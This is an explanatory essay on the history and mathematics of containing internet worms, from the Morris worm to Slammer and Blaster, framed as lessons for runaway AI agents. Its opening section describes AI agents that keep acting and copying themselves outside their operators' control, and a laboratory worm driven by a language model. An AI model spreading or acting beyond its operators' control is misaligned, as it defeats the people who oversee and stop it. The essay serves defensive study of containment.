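# How internet worms were contained, and what that teaches about runaway AI agents

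## How a worm spreads and the ways to stop it

An internet worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to cause widespread disruption, and SQL Slammer, Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry followed over the next three decades. Engineers, companies, volunteers and governments slowed or stopped these outbreaks, using some methods that worked much better than others. Their experience matters again because AI systems can now carry out parts of an attack unaided. An AI system that spread between computers outside anyone's control would pose many of the same problems and some new ones.

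### Worms, viruses, botnets and runaway agents

The word "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which described "tapeworm" programs that moved between computers. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, borrowed the name for programs they built around 1980 to do useful work across a network. Most later writers adopted the definition given by Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed the Morris worm. In *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), he defined a worm as a program that runs by itself and can pass "a fully working version of itself" to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs.

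Some real programs do not fit the distinction. Fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford conceded that his terms still lacked precision. The ILOVEYOU program of 2000, for example, spread very widely, but a person had to open each copy. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a US government manual, counts mass-mailing programs as worms, along with "network service worms", which enter through a flaw in software that listens for connections. It also advises organisations not to spend much time on classification, since most malware (malicious software) now mixes several methods. Network service worms matter most in the history of containment because they do not need anyone to click on anything, so they can spread as fast as the machines and the network allow.

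A botnet is a set of infected computers that one party can command remotely. Worms are one way to build a botnet, because each machine a worm infects can then receive commands. The command channel is the route that carries these commands, or new code, to the machines. Early botnets used an internet chat system for this, and defenders could shut one down by finding and disabling a single server. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) explains that later designs, in which the infected machines pass commands among themselves, are much harder to disable.

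A runaway AI agent is an AI system that keeps acting, and may keep spreading, outside the control of the people responsible for it. An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model to work out how to enter each machine it meets. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a fixed set of flaws was enough to interrupt them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory worm without that limit, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. An AI worm differs from an agent that spreads on its own initiative because a person launches the worm and wants it to spread, while nobody asked for the agent's copies.

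The difference affects the response because a worm's author usually hides, while the company running an escaped agent has good reason to want it stopped and may hold its logs, its passwords and the account that pays for its computing. Someone who launches an AI worm may also lose control of it, so the two cases can overlap. Worms can escape even when no one means harm. Spafford mentions that a few of the harmless Xerox worms got away from their makers during tests.

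### How fast an outbreak grows

Worms that pick their targets at random spread much as infectious diseases do, and researchers describe them with the same equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of susceptible machines, those the worm can infect, and I is the number it has infected so far. dI/dt is the rate at which I is growing at time t. The contact rate β is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every susceptible machine is still clean. (1 − I/N) is the share of susceptible machines not yet infected. It begins close to 1 and falls towards 0 as the worm spreads, and more of its attempts land on machines that already have it.

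The result is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. While I is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/β units of time. The number of new infections per unit of time peaks when half the susceptible machines are infected, then declines.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues break β down further for a worm that tries random addresses. If each infected machine tries r addresses per second, and there are 2³² possible addresses (about 4.3 billion), then β = rN/2³². A flaw in popular software therefore gives a worm more machines to infect and makes each attempt more likely to find one.

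Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They had hourly counts of the worm's attempts to connect to one organisation's network, and a β of 1.8 per hour matched the counts well. They kept the equation simple by assuming that nobody patches or switches off a machine during the outbreak, that every infected machine spreads the worm equally fast, that targets are truly random, and that an infected machine stays infected. The assumption about random targets matters a lot. In an earlier version of Code Red, a programming error made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so that version grew linearly and did not spread far.

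Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, especially early on, because β is only an average. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55% of susceptible machines on average, but about 80% in the runs near the top of the range. A worm that by chance finds a few susceptible machines quickly stays ahead of the average from then on. The researchers therefore judged defences against the fast runs, arguing that a system built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

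### A worked example

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) counted about 75,000 machines infected by SQL Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, 16.2 doublings take about 2.3 minutes, compared with about 10 hours at Code Red's pace of 37 minutes per doubling.

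Most of that time passes while the outbreak is still small. If defenders notice the worm when it has reached 750 machines, 1% of the total, fewer than seven doublings remain. They have about four hours to act at Code Red's doubling time and 56 seconds at Slammer's.

Constant doubling is an idealisation that overstates how fast a worm spreads in the later stages. On the logistic curve, a worm infects only half of 75,000 susceptible machines after 16.2 doubling times and takes about 19.4 to reach 90%, which would be 2.7 minutes for Slammer. Slammer actually passed 90% within the first ten minutes. After about three minutes, its own traffic had overloaded many of the networks it was using, which slowed its spread in a way the equation leaves out.

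The inputs are also less certain than they look. Staniford's β of 1.8 per hour implies that Code Red doubled every 23 minutes, not every 37. As a rough check, a 23-minute doubling time would give a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute, and a 37-minute doubling time about 1,700. The recorded peak was 2,000, so the true doubling time is probably between the two, and the comparison with Slammer holds with either figure.

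### When an outbreak dies out

Under the logistic equation, every susceptible machine eventually becomes infected. An outbreak can die out only if infected machines stop spreading the worm, because someone cleans them, disconnects them or turns them off. Let R be the average number of machines that an infected machine infects before that happens, in a population where no machine is protected. If an infected machine stays active for an average time D, then R = βD.

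Protecting a share p of the susceptible machines reduces the number that each infected machine infects from R to R(1 − p). If that number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the one before and the outbreak dies out. This happens when the protected share exceeds a threshold of 1 − 1/R. Epidemiologists use the same rule to set vaccination targets. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gives a threshold of 50% for R = 2 and 67% for R = 3, which is roughly the value for COVID-19.

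Worms are much worse than that. With Code Red's β of 1.8 per hour, if a typical infected server runs for a day before anyone deals with it, R is about 43 and the protected share has to exceed 97.7%. A machine spreading Slammer at its initial rate for one hour gives an R of about 290 and a threshold above 99.6%. Patching alone will rarely reach such levels. But R depends on D as much as on β, so disconnecting infected machines within minutes lowers the threshold to an achievable level.

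Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, reached the same rule by counting connection attempts instead of time. In their model of the early outbreak, each infected machine infects a random number of others, and the outbreak is certain to end only if that number averages 1 or less. For Code Red, with 360,000 susceptible machines, this limits each infected machine to about 11,930 attempts. At ten attempts a second, a machine reaches that limit in 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues found the same time limit in their simulations, where the worm was contained if every network blocked each infected machine within 20 minutes of its infection, but not if blocking took longer.

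The simple threshold assumes that all machines are equally exposed. Vegvari and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 in which differences in age and social contact cut the threshold to 43%, because the people with the most contacts catch the disease and become immune first. Patching may not reach the most exposed machines first. If careful organisations quickly patch machines that were already behind firewalls, while exposed and neglected machines stay unpatched, more than 1 − 1/R of all machines will need protection.

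### Four ways to intervene

Defenders can try to change each quantity in the model. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania (2008), prevention reduces the number of susceptible machines, containment reduces β, and treatment reduces I. Another possible defense depends on how the particular program works, so the equation has no term for it.

Administrators can protect susceptible machines by installing a patch, which is a software update that closes the flaw, or by switching off the vulnerable service. Code Red let researchers measure the effect. The worm stopped spreading at the end of 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August with the same code, but Staniford and colleagues fitted a β of 0.7 to the second outbreak, compared with 1.8 for the first. They concluded that more than half of the vulnerable servers had been fixed in between. Those fixes came far too late for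 the first outbreak, which had run its course in a day. A new patch usually takes days to write and test, even before anyone installs it.

Network operators can **block contact between machines** by dropping all traffic from addresses known to be infected, or any traffic that matches the worm's content. Blocking by content is more effective because one description of the worm blocks every copy. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, it contained a Code Red-like worm even with a delay of nearly two hours, while blocking by address worked only with a delay of up to 20 minutes. However, blocking by content relies on the worm's content staying the same from copy to copy.

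Both results also assume that every network takes part. When only the 40 best-connected internet service providers (ISPs) filtered traffic, the Code Red-like worm still reached fewer than 5% of susceptible machines. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered at their edge instead, it reached more than 25%. A worm ten times as fast reached at least 18% however quickly the ISPs reacted, even when the top 100 ISPs filtered traffic and covered 99.7% of the paths between networks.

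**Cleaning infected machines** lowers I directly, and it also lowers R because each machine spends less time spreading the worm. A machine that is cleaned but not patched can be infected again. Cleaning is also slow, and Livingood and colleagues warn that attempts to remove such software often fail or only partly succeed. They say the one generally reliable method is to erase the machine and reinstall everything, which is more than many owners can manage.

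**Defenders can cut a worm's command channel or trigger a stop condition.** Cutting the channel prevents anyone from sending new orders to the infected machines, but they stay infected and may go on infecting others. A stop condition, or kill switch, makes the program itself stop, whether its author included the condition deliberately or by accident. Code Red stopped spreading on 19 July because of its internal date check, but some infected servers had the wrong date set and kept the worm alive until August. Only measures of this kind can reach every copy at once without anyone having to visit the machines. They are available only if the program accepts remote commands or checks a condition that defenders can find and influence.

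The outbreaks from the Morris worm to WannaCry test these four measures in practice.

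## The Morris worm of 1988 and the founding of CERT

In 1988 the internet was mainly a research network of about 60,000 computers in the United States and overseas, and no single organisation ran it. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, had found several weaknesses in these machines and wrote a worm to demonstrate them. He released it on the evening of Wednesday 2 November. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention or interfering with normal work.

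The worm could infect VAX and Sun 3 computers that ran versions of the Unix operating system derived from one developed at the University of California, Berkeley. It exploited one flaw in a program that delivered mail and another in a program that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used "trusted" connections, which let people move between machines without entering a password. A machine could therefore remain vulnerable after its administrator closed one of these routes.

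### The first night

In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) pieced together a chronology from emails and online postings. The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. Eastern time, although the court found that Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. By 6:30 p.m. it had spread from the University of Pittsburgh to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and staff at Stanford found it at 9 p.m. At 10 p.m. it entered a machine at Berkeley, where Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon noticed the unusual load. By 11:40 p.m. researchers there had worked out two of the ways it spread and begun shutting down other network services as a precaution.

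Machines were already failing under the load. The worm reached one at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m., and within an hour about 100 processes were waiting to run, compared with fewer than 10 normally. Princeton's main computer crashed after the worm arrived at 12:21 a.m. Peter Yee, at Berkeley, wrote "We are under attack" to a mailing list about the network at 2:38 a.m.

Clifford Stoll, a researcher at Harvard, estimated in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) that the worm had infected roughly 1,000 machines by about 4 a.m. That is ten doublings in eleven hours, or one every 66 minutes, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red in 2001. By then the worm was slowing its own spread by overloading the network with traffic, as Slammer did later.

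### The reinfection rule and the figure of 6,000

Morris had tried to keep the worm inconspicuous by making it check whether a machine already had a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. He also expected routine shutdowns, every week or two, to clear out copies before they built up.

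One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If one in seven of those attempts had left an extra copy, a susceptible machine would have accumulated about 32. Spafford read the code slightly differently from the court. He found that one copy in seven never checked for others. Even copies that were due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first.

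The mistake helped the defenders. Mark Eichin, who helped take the worm apart at MIT, concluded in an early analysis that people noticed it because it multiplied so much faster than its author expected.

Nobody counted the machines that the Morris worm infected. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) trace the usual figure of 6,000 to two of their MIT colleagues, who told a television crew on Thursday evening that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 10% was "a pure guess", but journalists applied it to the whole internet, and some then reported that the worm had hit "at least 6,000" machines.

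The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later looked into the number. GAO (1989) cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Spafford wrote that it affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. The lower range is better supported because it at least draws on reports from more than one site.

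### Taking the worm apart

No one had the job of responding to an outbreak across the internet, so volunteers did it, as they would again with Conficker twenty years later. At 5:54 a.m. on Thursday, about 13 hours after the release, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for the mail program. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, a standard tool that the worm needed to assemble itself on each new machine. This worked because every copy of the worm looked for the compiler under the same name. Eichin and Rochlis considered the advice very wise because it also protected machines against infection by routes that nobody had yet discovered.

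At Purdue University, Spafford found the worm at 7:30 a.m. His machines were too overloaded to show him Bostic's message, and he assumed an old hardware fault had returned. Once he had read the message, he forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. They exchanged findings all day, and the group grew into a mailing list with over 300 recipients. That evening the Purdue staff confirmed another simple defence. Creating a directory with a name the worm needed for one of its files stopped it from infecting the machine.

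At MIT, staff and members of a volunteer student organisation worked through Thursday night to decompile the worm, or reconstruct readable source code from the program that computers run. They also let it infect a machine on an isolated network to watch it. They finished decompiling it at 5 a.m. on Friday, four hours before a separate group at Berkeley did. The Berkeley group had help from experts attending a Unix workshop, who "luckily happened to be in town".

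Bostic had already issued patches for both software flaws on Thursday evening, about 26 hours after the release, so stopping the worm did not depend on decompiling it. But many administrators feared that the worm was secretly altering or destroying files, and the decompiled code showed that it was not.

The MIT team decided not to publish its reconstructed source code, because someone could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again. Most of the other groups made the same choice. They were willing to explain how the worm worked, since building a new one from a description would take far more skill.

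### Fixes that arrived late

Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines. At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency cut the links between Arpanet, the original research network, and Milnet, its military counterpart, and kept them closed for almost a day. Disconnecting stopped the worm from entering or leaving a site, but it also kept out the patches. Some sites turned off only their mail, which was worse because it blocked most of the warnings while the worm could still get in by other routes. Staff at MIT's Media Lab told users that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

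Even sites that stayed connected often waited hours for information.

| Sent on Thursday 3 November | Message | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 3:34 a.m. | Anonymous warning with three steps to stop the worm | Reached MIT at least 26 hours later |
| 8:07 a.m. | A Berkeley researcher's explanation of the flaw in the user-lookup program | His colleagues did not read it for more than 12 hours |
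| 8:18 a.m. | Spafford's copy of Bostic's warning | Reached the University of Maryland at about 9 p.m. |
| About 6 p.m. | An explanation of the user-lookup flaw from Purdue | A mail error kept it from leaving Purdue |
| 7:19 p.m. | Berkeley's patches for both software flaws | Arrived corrupted, and many sites had to wait until Friday |

The anonymous warning came from Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris at Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned after realising that the worm was out of control. Sudduth's message covered the flaw in the user-lookup program more than four hours before anyone at Berkeley worked it out, and 16 hours before a full description reached Spafford's mailing list. Eichin and Rochlis say the message was delayed 26 hours, but the routing record they print shows it reaching MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. Either way, it arrived after the patches,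 and in the meantime researchers at Berkeley, Purdue and MIT had each discovered the flaw themselves.

Recipients also had no way to check who had written a patch or whether it was safe. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice, got its first patch on Thursday evening and had no Unix expert on site to judge it. When the MIT team called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attackers.

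### How much depended on this particular worm

The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) acknowledged that the Pentagon had been fortunate, crediting the escape from catastrophe to "a few talented people" and "the specific nature of this virus".

The worm contained no code to damage files or steal data. Its victims lost computing and staff time, and the appeal court put the cost at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them. If the worm had erased files on arrival, patches issued after 26 hours would have protected only the machines it had not yet reached.

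The responders also belonged to a small community and had each other's telephone numbers. Many had the source code of the affected programs, so they could write patches without waiting for a manufacturer. Many administrators outside that community learned of the worm from newspapers or television, and some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks later. More than a month after the outbreak, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws.

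Identifying the author quickly did much less to contain the worm. John Markoff of the *New York Times* told Spafford on Friday evening that he had confirmed the name, but the patches were already out by then. Morris's knowledge could have helped on Thursday morning, but the clogged network delayed Sudduth's message. Morris could not shut the worm down himself either, because he had not built in a kill switch.

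A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors only had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation.

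### CERT and FIRST

On 8 November, more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to review the outbreak. They credited an "old boy network" of computer scientists with stopping the worm, and gave no credit to government staff. Their 11 recommendations included a coordination centre that people could reach at any hour, a bank of telephone lines for distributing patches if the network failed, and a way to verify where a patch came from. Eichin and Rochlis, who both attended, doubted that the proposals would work and noted that no software manufacturer had taken part.

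Within weeks, DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that had created Arpanet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later known as the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Spafford attributes the decision partly to a separate break-in on 29 November, after which officials again cut the links between Milnet and Arpanet and two days of confusion followed. GAO dates the centre's creation to mid-November, so the break-in probably added urgency to an existing plan.

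*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes CERT's modest start, with only "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. The Defense Department announced the centre on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no background in computer security. They took down the details of each call and passed the problem to someone with the right knowledge. Within months, more than 100 outside specialists had agreed to be on call. Most of the staff had not been in the group that stopped the worm, so callers had to trust the centre itself rather than a person they knew.

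CERT could collect reports, put experts in touch with one another, and recommend action. GAO said CERT had "no authority", so it could not order a site to disconnect or install a patch, or order a manufacturer to write one. GAO wanted the White House science adviser to organise a group of government agencies to set security policy for the whole internet. It was also unclear whom CERT would serve. Spafford understood that it would serve only Arpanet and Milnet, while GAO described a mandate to support all of the internet's research users.

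Other organisations soon formed their own teams, but the teams shared information poorly, as a new worm showed. In October 1989 the WANK worm, short for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", infected machines around the world that used DECnet, a different set of network protocols. Experts at several sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their work kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams set up a joint system to improve coordination, and in 1992 it took the name Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST.

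FIRST tried to preserve personal trust as it grew. An existing member had to nominate each new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. By March 1993, FIRST had 21 teams, 16 in the United States and five in Europe. The internet was growing much faster. By FIRST's account, it went from 60,000 machines in 1988 to 150 million by 2002.

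## SQL Slammer in 2003: filtering by network operators

SQL Slammer appeared just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, shortly after midnight on the US East Coast. CERT and other response teams had existed for more than a decade, but the worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone could react. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program, and in a smaller version that some other applications included. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had found the flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, six months before the outbreak.

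Many administrators had not installed the patch, and some had reasons. John Kristoff writes in *Remembering SQL Slammer* that the patch caused problems on working systems, and that Microsoft issued further patches and then withdrew them. One administrator told BetaNews (*MS SQL Server Worm Cripples Internet*, 2003) that Microsoft's own checking tool had failed to detect that the patch was missing. Dacey, testifying to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of GAO (*Information Security*, 2003), said that Slammer had reportedly infected some of Microsoft's machines too.

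### Why Slammer was so fast

Slammer and Code Red both tried random addresses, but Code Red used TCP, a protocol that makes the sender wait for a reply before sending any data. Most random addresses never reply, so Code Red spent most of its time waiting. Slammer used UDP, which sends data without opening a connection. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, about a tenth of the size of Code Red, which was enough to infect a susceptible server. An infected server could therefore send out copies as fast as its network link could carry them.

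In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore and colleagues report that one infected machine sent 26,000 packets a second and that the early average was about 4,000 per machine. Their simulations of Code Red assume ten a second. Slammer had only about a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, which offset part of this advantage, but the number of infected machines still doubled every 8.5 seconds. Code Red took 14 hours to infect almost 360,000 machines.

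The usual total of 75,000 infected machines is a minimum. Researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but because of mistakes in the worm's code for picking random targets, each copy cycled through only part of the internet. Many copies therefore never contacted the networks that the researchers were monitoring. Different copies covered different parts of the internet, so the mistakes did not protect anyone, but they did make it harder to compile a list of infected machines for cleaning.

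Congestion slowed Slammer after about three minutes, when the infected machines were sending a total of 55 million packets a second. If all 75,000 were running, each was sending about 730 a second, less than a fifth of the early average, because they were competing for the same links.

### Banks, airlines and emergency services

Slammer caused harm through the traffic it generated, mostly inside organisations whose own machines were infected. It had no code for destroying or stealing data. A few infected servers could fill a site's internet link and cut off every other computer there. Most backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between smaller ones, stayed up.

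The worm disrupted a 911 centre near Seattle that served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. Dacey testified that the worm had reportedly shut the centre down, but CBS News reported that dispatchers carried on for hours with paper and pencil. Bank of America said that most of its 13,000 cash machines could not process transactions for part of Saturday, according to a news story reposted on the Information Security News mailing list. The same story describes delays and cancellations at Continental Airlines, where the worm overwhelmed the online ticketing system and self-service kiosks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that Slammer had also entered a nuclear power plant's network and disrupted two important systems.

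### Blocking one port

Operators first had to work out what they were seeing. *Level3 routing issues* (2003), a thread on the North American network operators' mailing list NANOG, began as a question about routing at Level 3, a backbone company. One operator had traffic alarms on nearly half of his network's connections. By 1:19 a.m. Eastern time, about 50 minutes after the worm appeared, another had found that the new traffic came from all over the world and was all addressed to UDP port 1434.

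A port is a number in each packet that identifies which program on the receiving machine should get the packet. Port 1434 belonged to a service that helps other programs find a database on a server. Operators added a one-line rule to the routers at the edge of their networks to drop every UDP packet addressed to that port and let everything else through.

Routers count the packets that match each rule, so operators could check their choice of filter almost immediately. On one network, 94% of packets matched. In *New worm/DOS/Level3 routing issues*, Bates (2003) reported that 445,523 outgoing packets matched in about two minutes on a router that had been close to overload. That is about 3,700 packets a second, roughly what a single average infected server sent in the worm's early phase.

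In *New worm / port 1434*, Call (2003) described filtering packets in both directions at his network's connections to other networks. Blocking incoming packets protected any vulnerable machines inside, and blocking outgoing packets stopped infected machines from filling the links to other networks. Neither rule affected traffic within the network, so staff still had to find the infected machines and disconnect them.

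Operators could do all this without understanding the worm, because they needed only its port number. Kyle (2003), an administrator at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, guessed wrongly that it was getting in through web server software. In a notice posted to the Bugtraq mailing list, the router manufacturer Cisco acknowledged that no definitive analysis existed yet.

Filtering also blocked little legitimate traffic, because few people needed to reach port 1434 across the open internet. Code Red had been much harder to block. It used TCP port 80, the standard port for websites, so an organisation that blocked incoming traffic on that port also took its own public site offline. Some organisations used a Cisco feature that blocked traffic containing text specific to the worm and let other web traffic through. Operators had hours to act against Code Red, but they set up these defences by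 hand, one network at a time, and protected only parts of the internet.

### Restarting and patching

Slammer existed only in a machine's memory, so restarting the machine removed the worm but left the flaw. Moore and colleagues estimated that traffic at the worm's peak would reach more than 90% of all internet addresses in little more than ten minutes, so an unpatched server could soon be infected again. British government advice, which the Australian response team AUSCERT passed on, was to download the patch, restart the machine, and then install the patch.

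Filters gave administrators time to do this but also made it hard to tell whether a patch had worked. Some operators doubted that Microsoft's latest service pack, a bundle of updates, included the right fix. In a message quoted on the NANOG mailing list (2003), Dave Stewart wrote that he had installed it and then reopened the port. The worm's packets hit his server repeatedly over the next hour or so without infecting it.

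### Too late to prevent the outbreak

Many sites began filtering within an hour of the worm's release, and major providers were doing so by mid-morning on Saturday. This was quick by the standards of 1988, but the worm had almost finished spreading within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that filtering controlled the traffic and "did nothing to limit the worm's spread". CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) also warned that filtering could only limit the damage done by machines already infected.

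The exceptions were a few networks that had blocked port 1434 before the worm arrived. CERT generally advised organisations to block incoming traffic to any service they did not mean to offer to the public, a rule they could apply without warning of a particular worm.

Operators could restore the network because Slammer kept sending packets long after it had run out of machines to infect. Moore and colleagues noted that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped then and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. They estimated that if Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

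### How quickly filters would have to work

In the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, defenders had 20 minutes to block a Code Red-like worm by address, or about two hours to block it by content. Moore and colleagues also tested faster worms, again assuming at first that every network took part. They defined reaction time as the delay between a machine's infection and the start of blocking by other networks, and measured how far the worm had spread after 24 hours. For a worm making 100 attempts a second, ten times as many as Code Red, networks had to react within three minutes by address or 18 minutes by content to limit infection to 10% of susceptible machines. At 1,000 attempts a second, even blocking by content had to begin within two minutes.

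Slammer was close to that last case. In the growth model, its 4,000 attempts a second among 75,000 machines give the same rate of spread as about 830 a second among the simulation's 360,000. At its measured doubling time, Slammer would have reached 10% of its victims in about 110 seconds, well before congestion slowed it.

Containment was even harder when only some networks filtered traffic, although the 20 best-connected ISPs alone could hold the Code Red-like worm to a minority of machines. Filtering at the edge of half of all customer networks (more than 5,000) could not keep it to 10% of machines. Filtering by large ISPs was more effective because they carry traffic between other networks, and the ten largest covered almost 90% of the paths between susceptible machines.

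A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still spread through gaps in the filtering when the top 100 ISPs took part, and Slammer was about 80 times as fast as Code Red. Better coordination among the largest operators would therefore not have contained Slammer, even with instant detection.

### Limiting new connections

Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had proposed a defence that did not depend on anyone recognising the worm. In *Throttling Viruses*, he observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, as fast as it can. An ordinary computer contacts new machines much less often and mostly returns to ones it has used recently. Limiting the rate of new contacts should therefore slow a worm and barely affect normal use.

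Twycross and Williamson built a version of the throttle that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses (*Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, 2003). Connections to those addresses go through immediately. Once the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue, and the throttle releases one address from the queue each second. A legitimate program that briefly exceeds the limit is delayed only briefly. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle treats the machine as infected and blocks all further connections.

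In laboratory tests, a UDP version of the throttle stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any packets got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that made only 20 connection attempts a second, and let five connections through.

The throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it, so an owner who installs one mostly protects other people and has less incentive to be first. On a network of 16 susceptible machines without throttles, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow the worm. With throttles on at least three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread. Traffic fell even at the lower levels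 of installation, by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had throttles and by more than half when half did.

A worm could also stay just below the limit. Moore and colleagues noted that throttling every machine would slow a worm by up to a factor of ten but leave its growth exponential. That estimate fits Code Red, which would have slowed from about ten attempts a second to one. Slammer would have slowed far more. At one new address a second, it would have doubled about every 11 hours and taken roughly a week to infect 75,000 machines, which would have given people time to respond.

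Hewlett-Packard planned to offer the software on some of its servers, according to eWeek. Kristoff, a network operator at DePaul University in 2003, set a simpler limit on the campus routers. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), he says he allowed each 100-megabit connection to send only 10 megabits a second of UDP traffic to outside networks. The limit kept an infected machine from flooding the university's link, and staff could identify the machine when it hit the limit. He left port 1434 open to avoid disrupting legitimate traffic.

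### What filtering needs

Filtering by port works only if routers can recognise the traffic, and every copy of Slammer used the same port and the same 376 bytes of code. Six weeks later, Vadim Antonov warned that a worm could make such filters useless by varying the port from one target to the next (Antonov (2003), in *Port 445 issues*). Kristoff says later worm authors also learned to add delays so that their worms would not flood the network and draw attention.

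Filtering also works best when the blocked route has little legitimate use. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had used the port for websites, or the one for looking up internet names, filtering might have done more harm than the worm. Even blocking port 1434 caused minor lasting problems, because many operators never removed their "temporary" filters. Kristoff monitored about 300 systems for several weeks around the worm's twentieth anniversary and found no trace of Slammer. But an ordinary name lookup to a server at Northwestern University still failed if the computer making it happened to use port 1434 to receive the reply.

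Finally, operators have to be able and willing to act. One contributor to the NANOG discussion could no longer log in to his router because the worm's traffic had locked it up. Many backbone operators had spare capacity and kept forwarding the worm's packets to smaller networks that could not handle them. They saw their job as delivering traffic, not inspecting it, and Kristoff writes that many still reject calls to filter by default. Large networks agreed to block port 1434 temporarily, but Sean Donelan, another operator, wrote that backbones did this to manage excessive traffic, not to protect users. A worm that spread without straining their equipment would have given them less reason to block it.

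## Worms released to fight worms, from Welchia to Hajime

Filtering controlled Slammer's traffic but did not repair vulnerable machines. Their owners had to do that, and many did it late or never. In August 2003 someone tried to repair machines for their owners with a counter-worm, a self-spreading program released to remove or block another worm.

### Blaster and the retired address

Welchia targeted Blaster, a worm that appeared on 11 August 2003 and spread among computers running Windows XP and Windows 2000. Blaster used a flaw in the Windows component that handles requests from programs on other machines. Microsoft had patched the flaw the month before, according to HITB's *Blaster from the past* (2013).

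Blaster's author had also programmed infected machines to flood Microsoft's update site with connection requests from 16 August until the end of the year. Many owners would have gone to that site for the patch. CERT/CC (2003) suggested that organisations could block outgoing traffic to the site, but warned that this might be difficult because the site's name did not always lead to the same numerical address.

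Microsoft had an easier option because, according to eWeek's *Blasters Near Miss and an Apology From Microsoft*, the worm's author had chosen an address that only redirected visitors to the real update site. On Friday 15 August, Microsoft removed that name from the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find each other, so infected machines could no longer look up their target. *Windows Update Site Withstands Blaster* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the real site was working normally that day.

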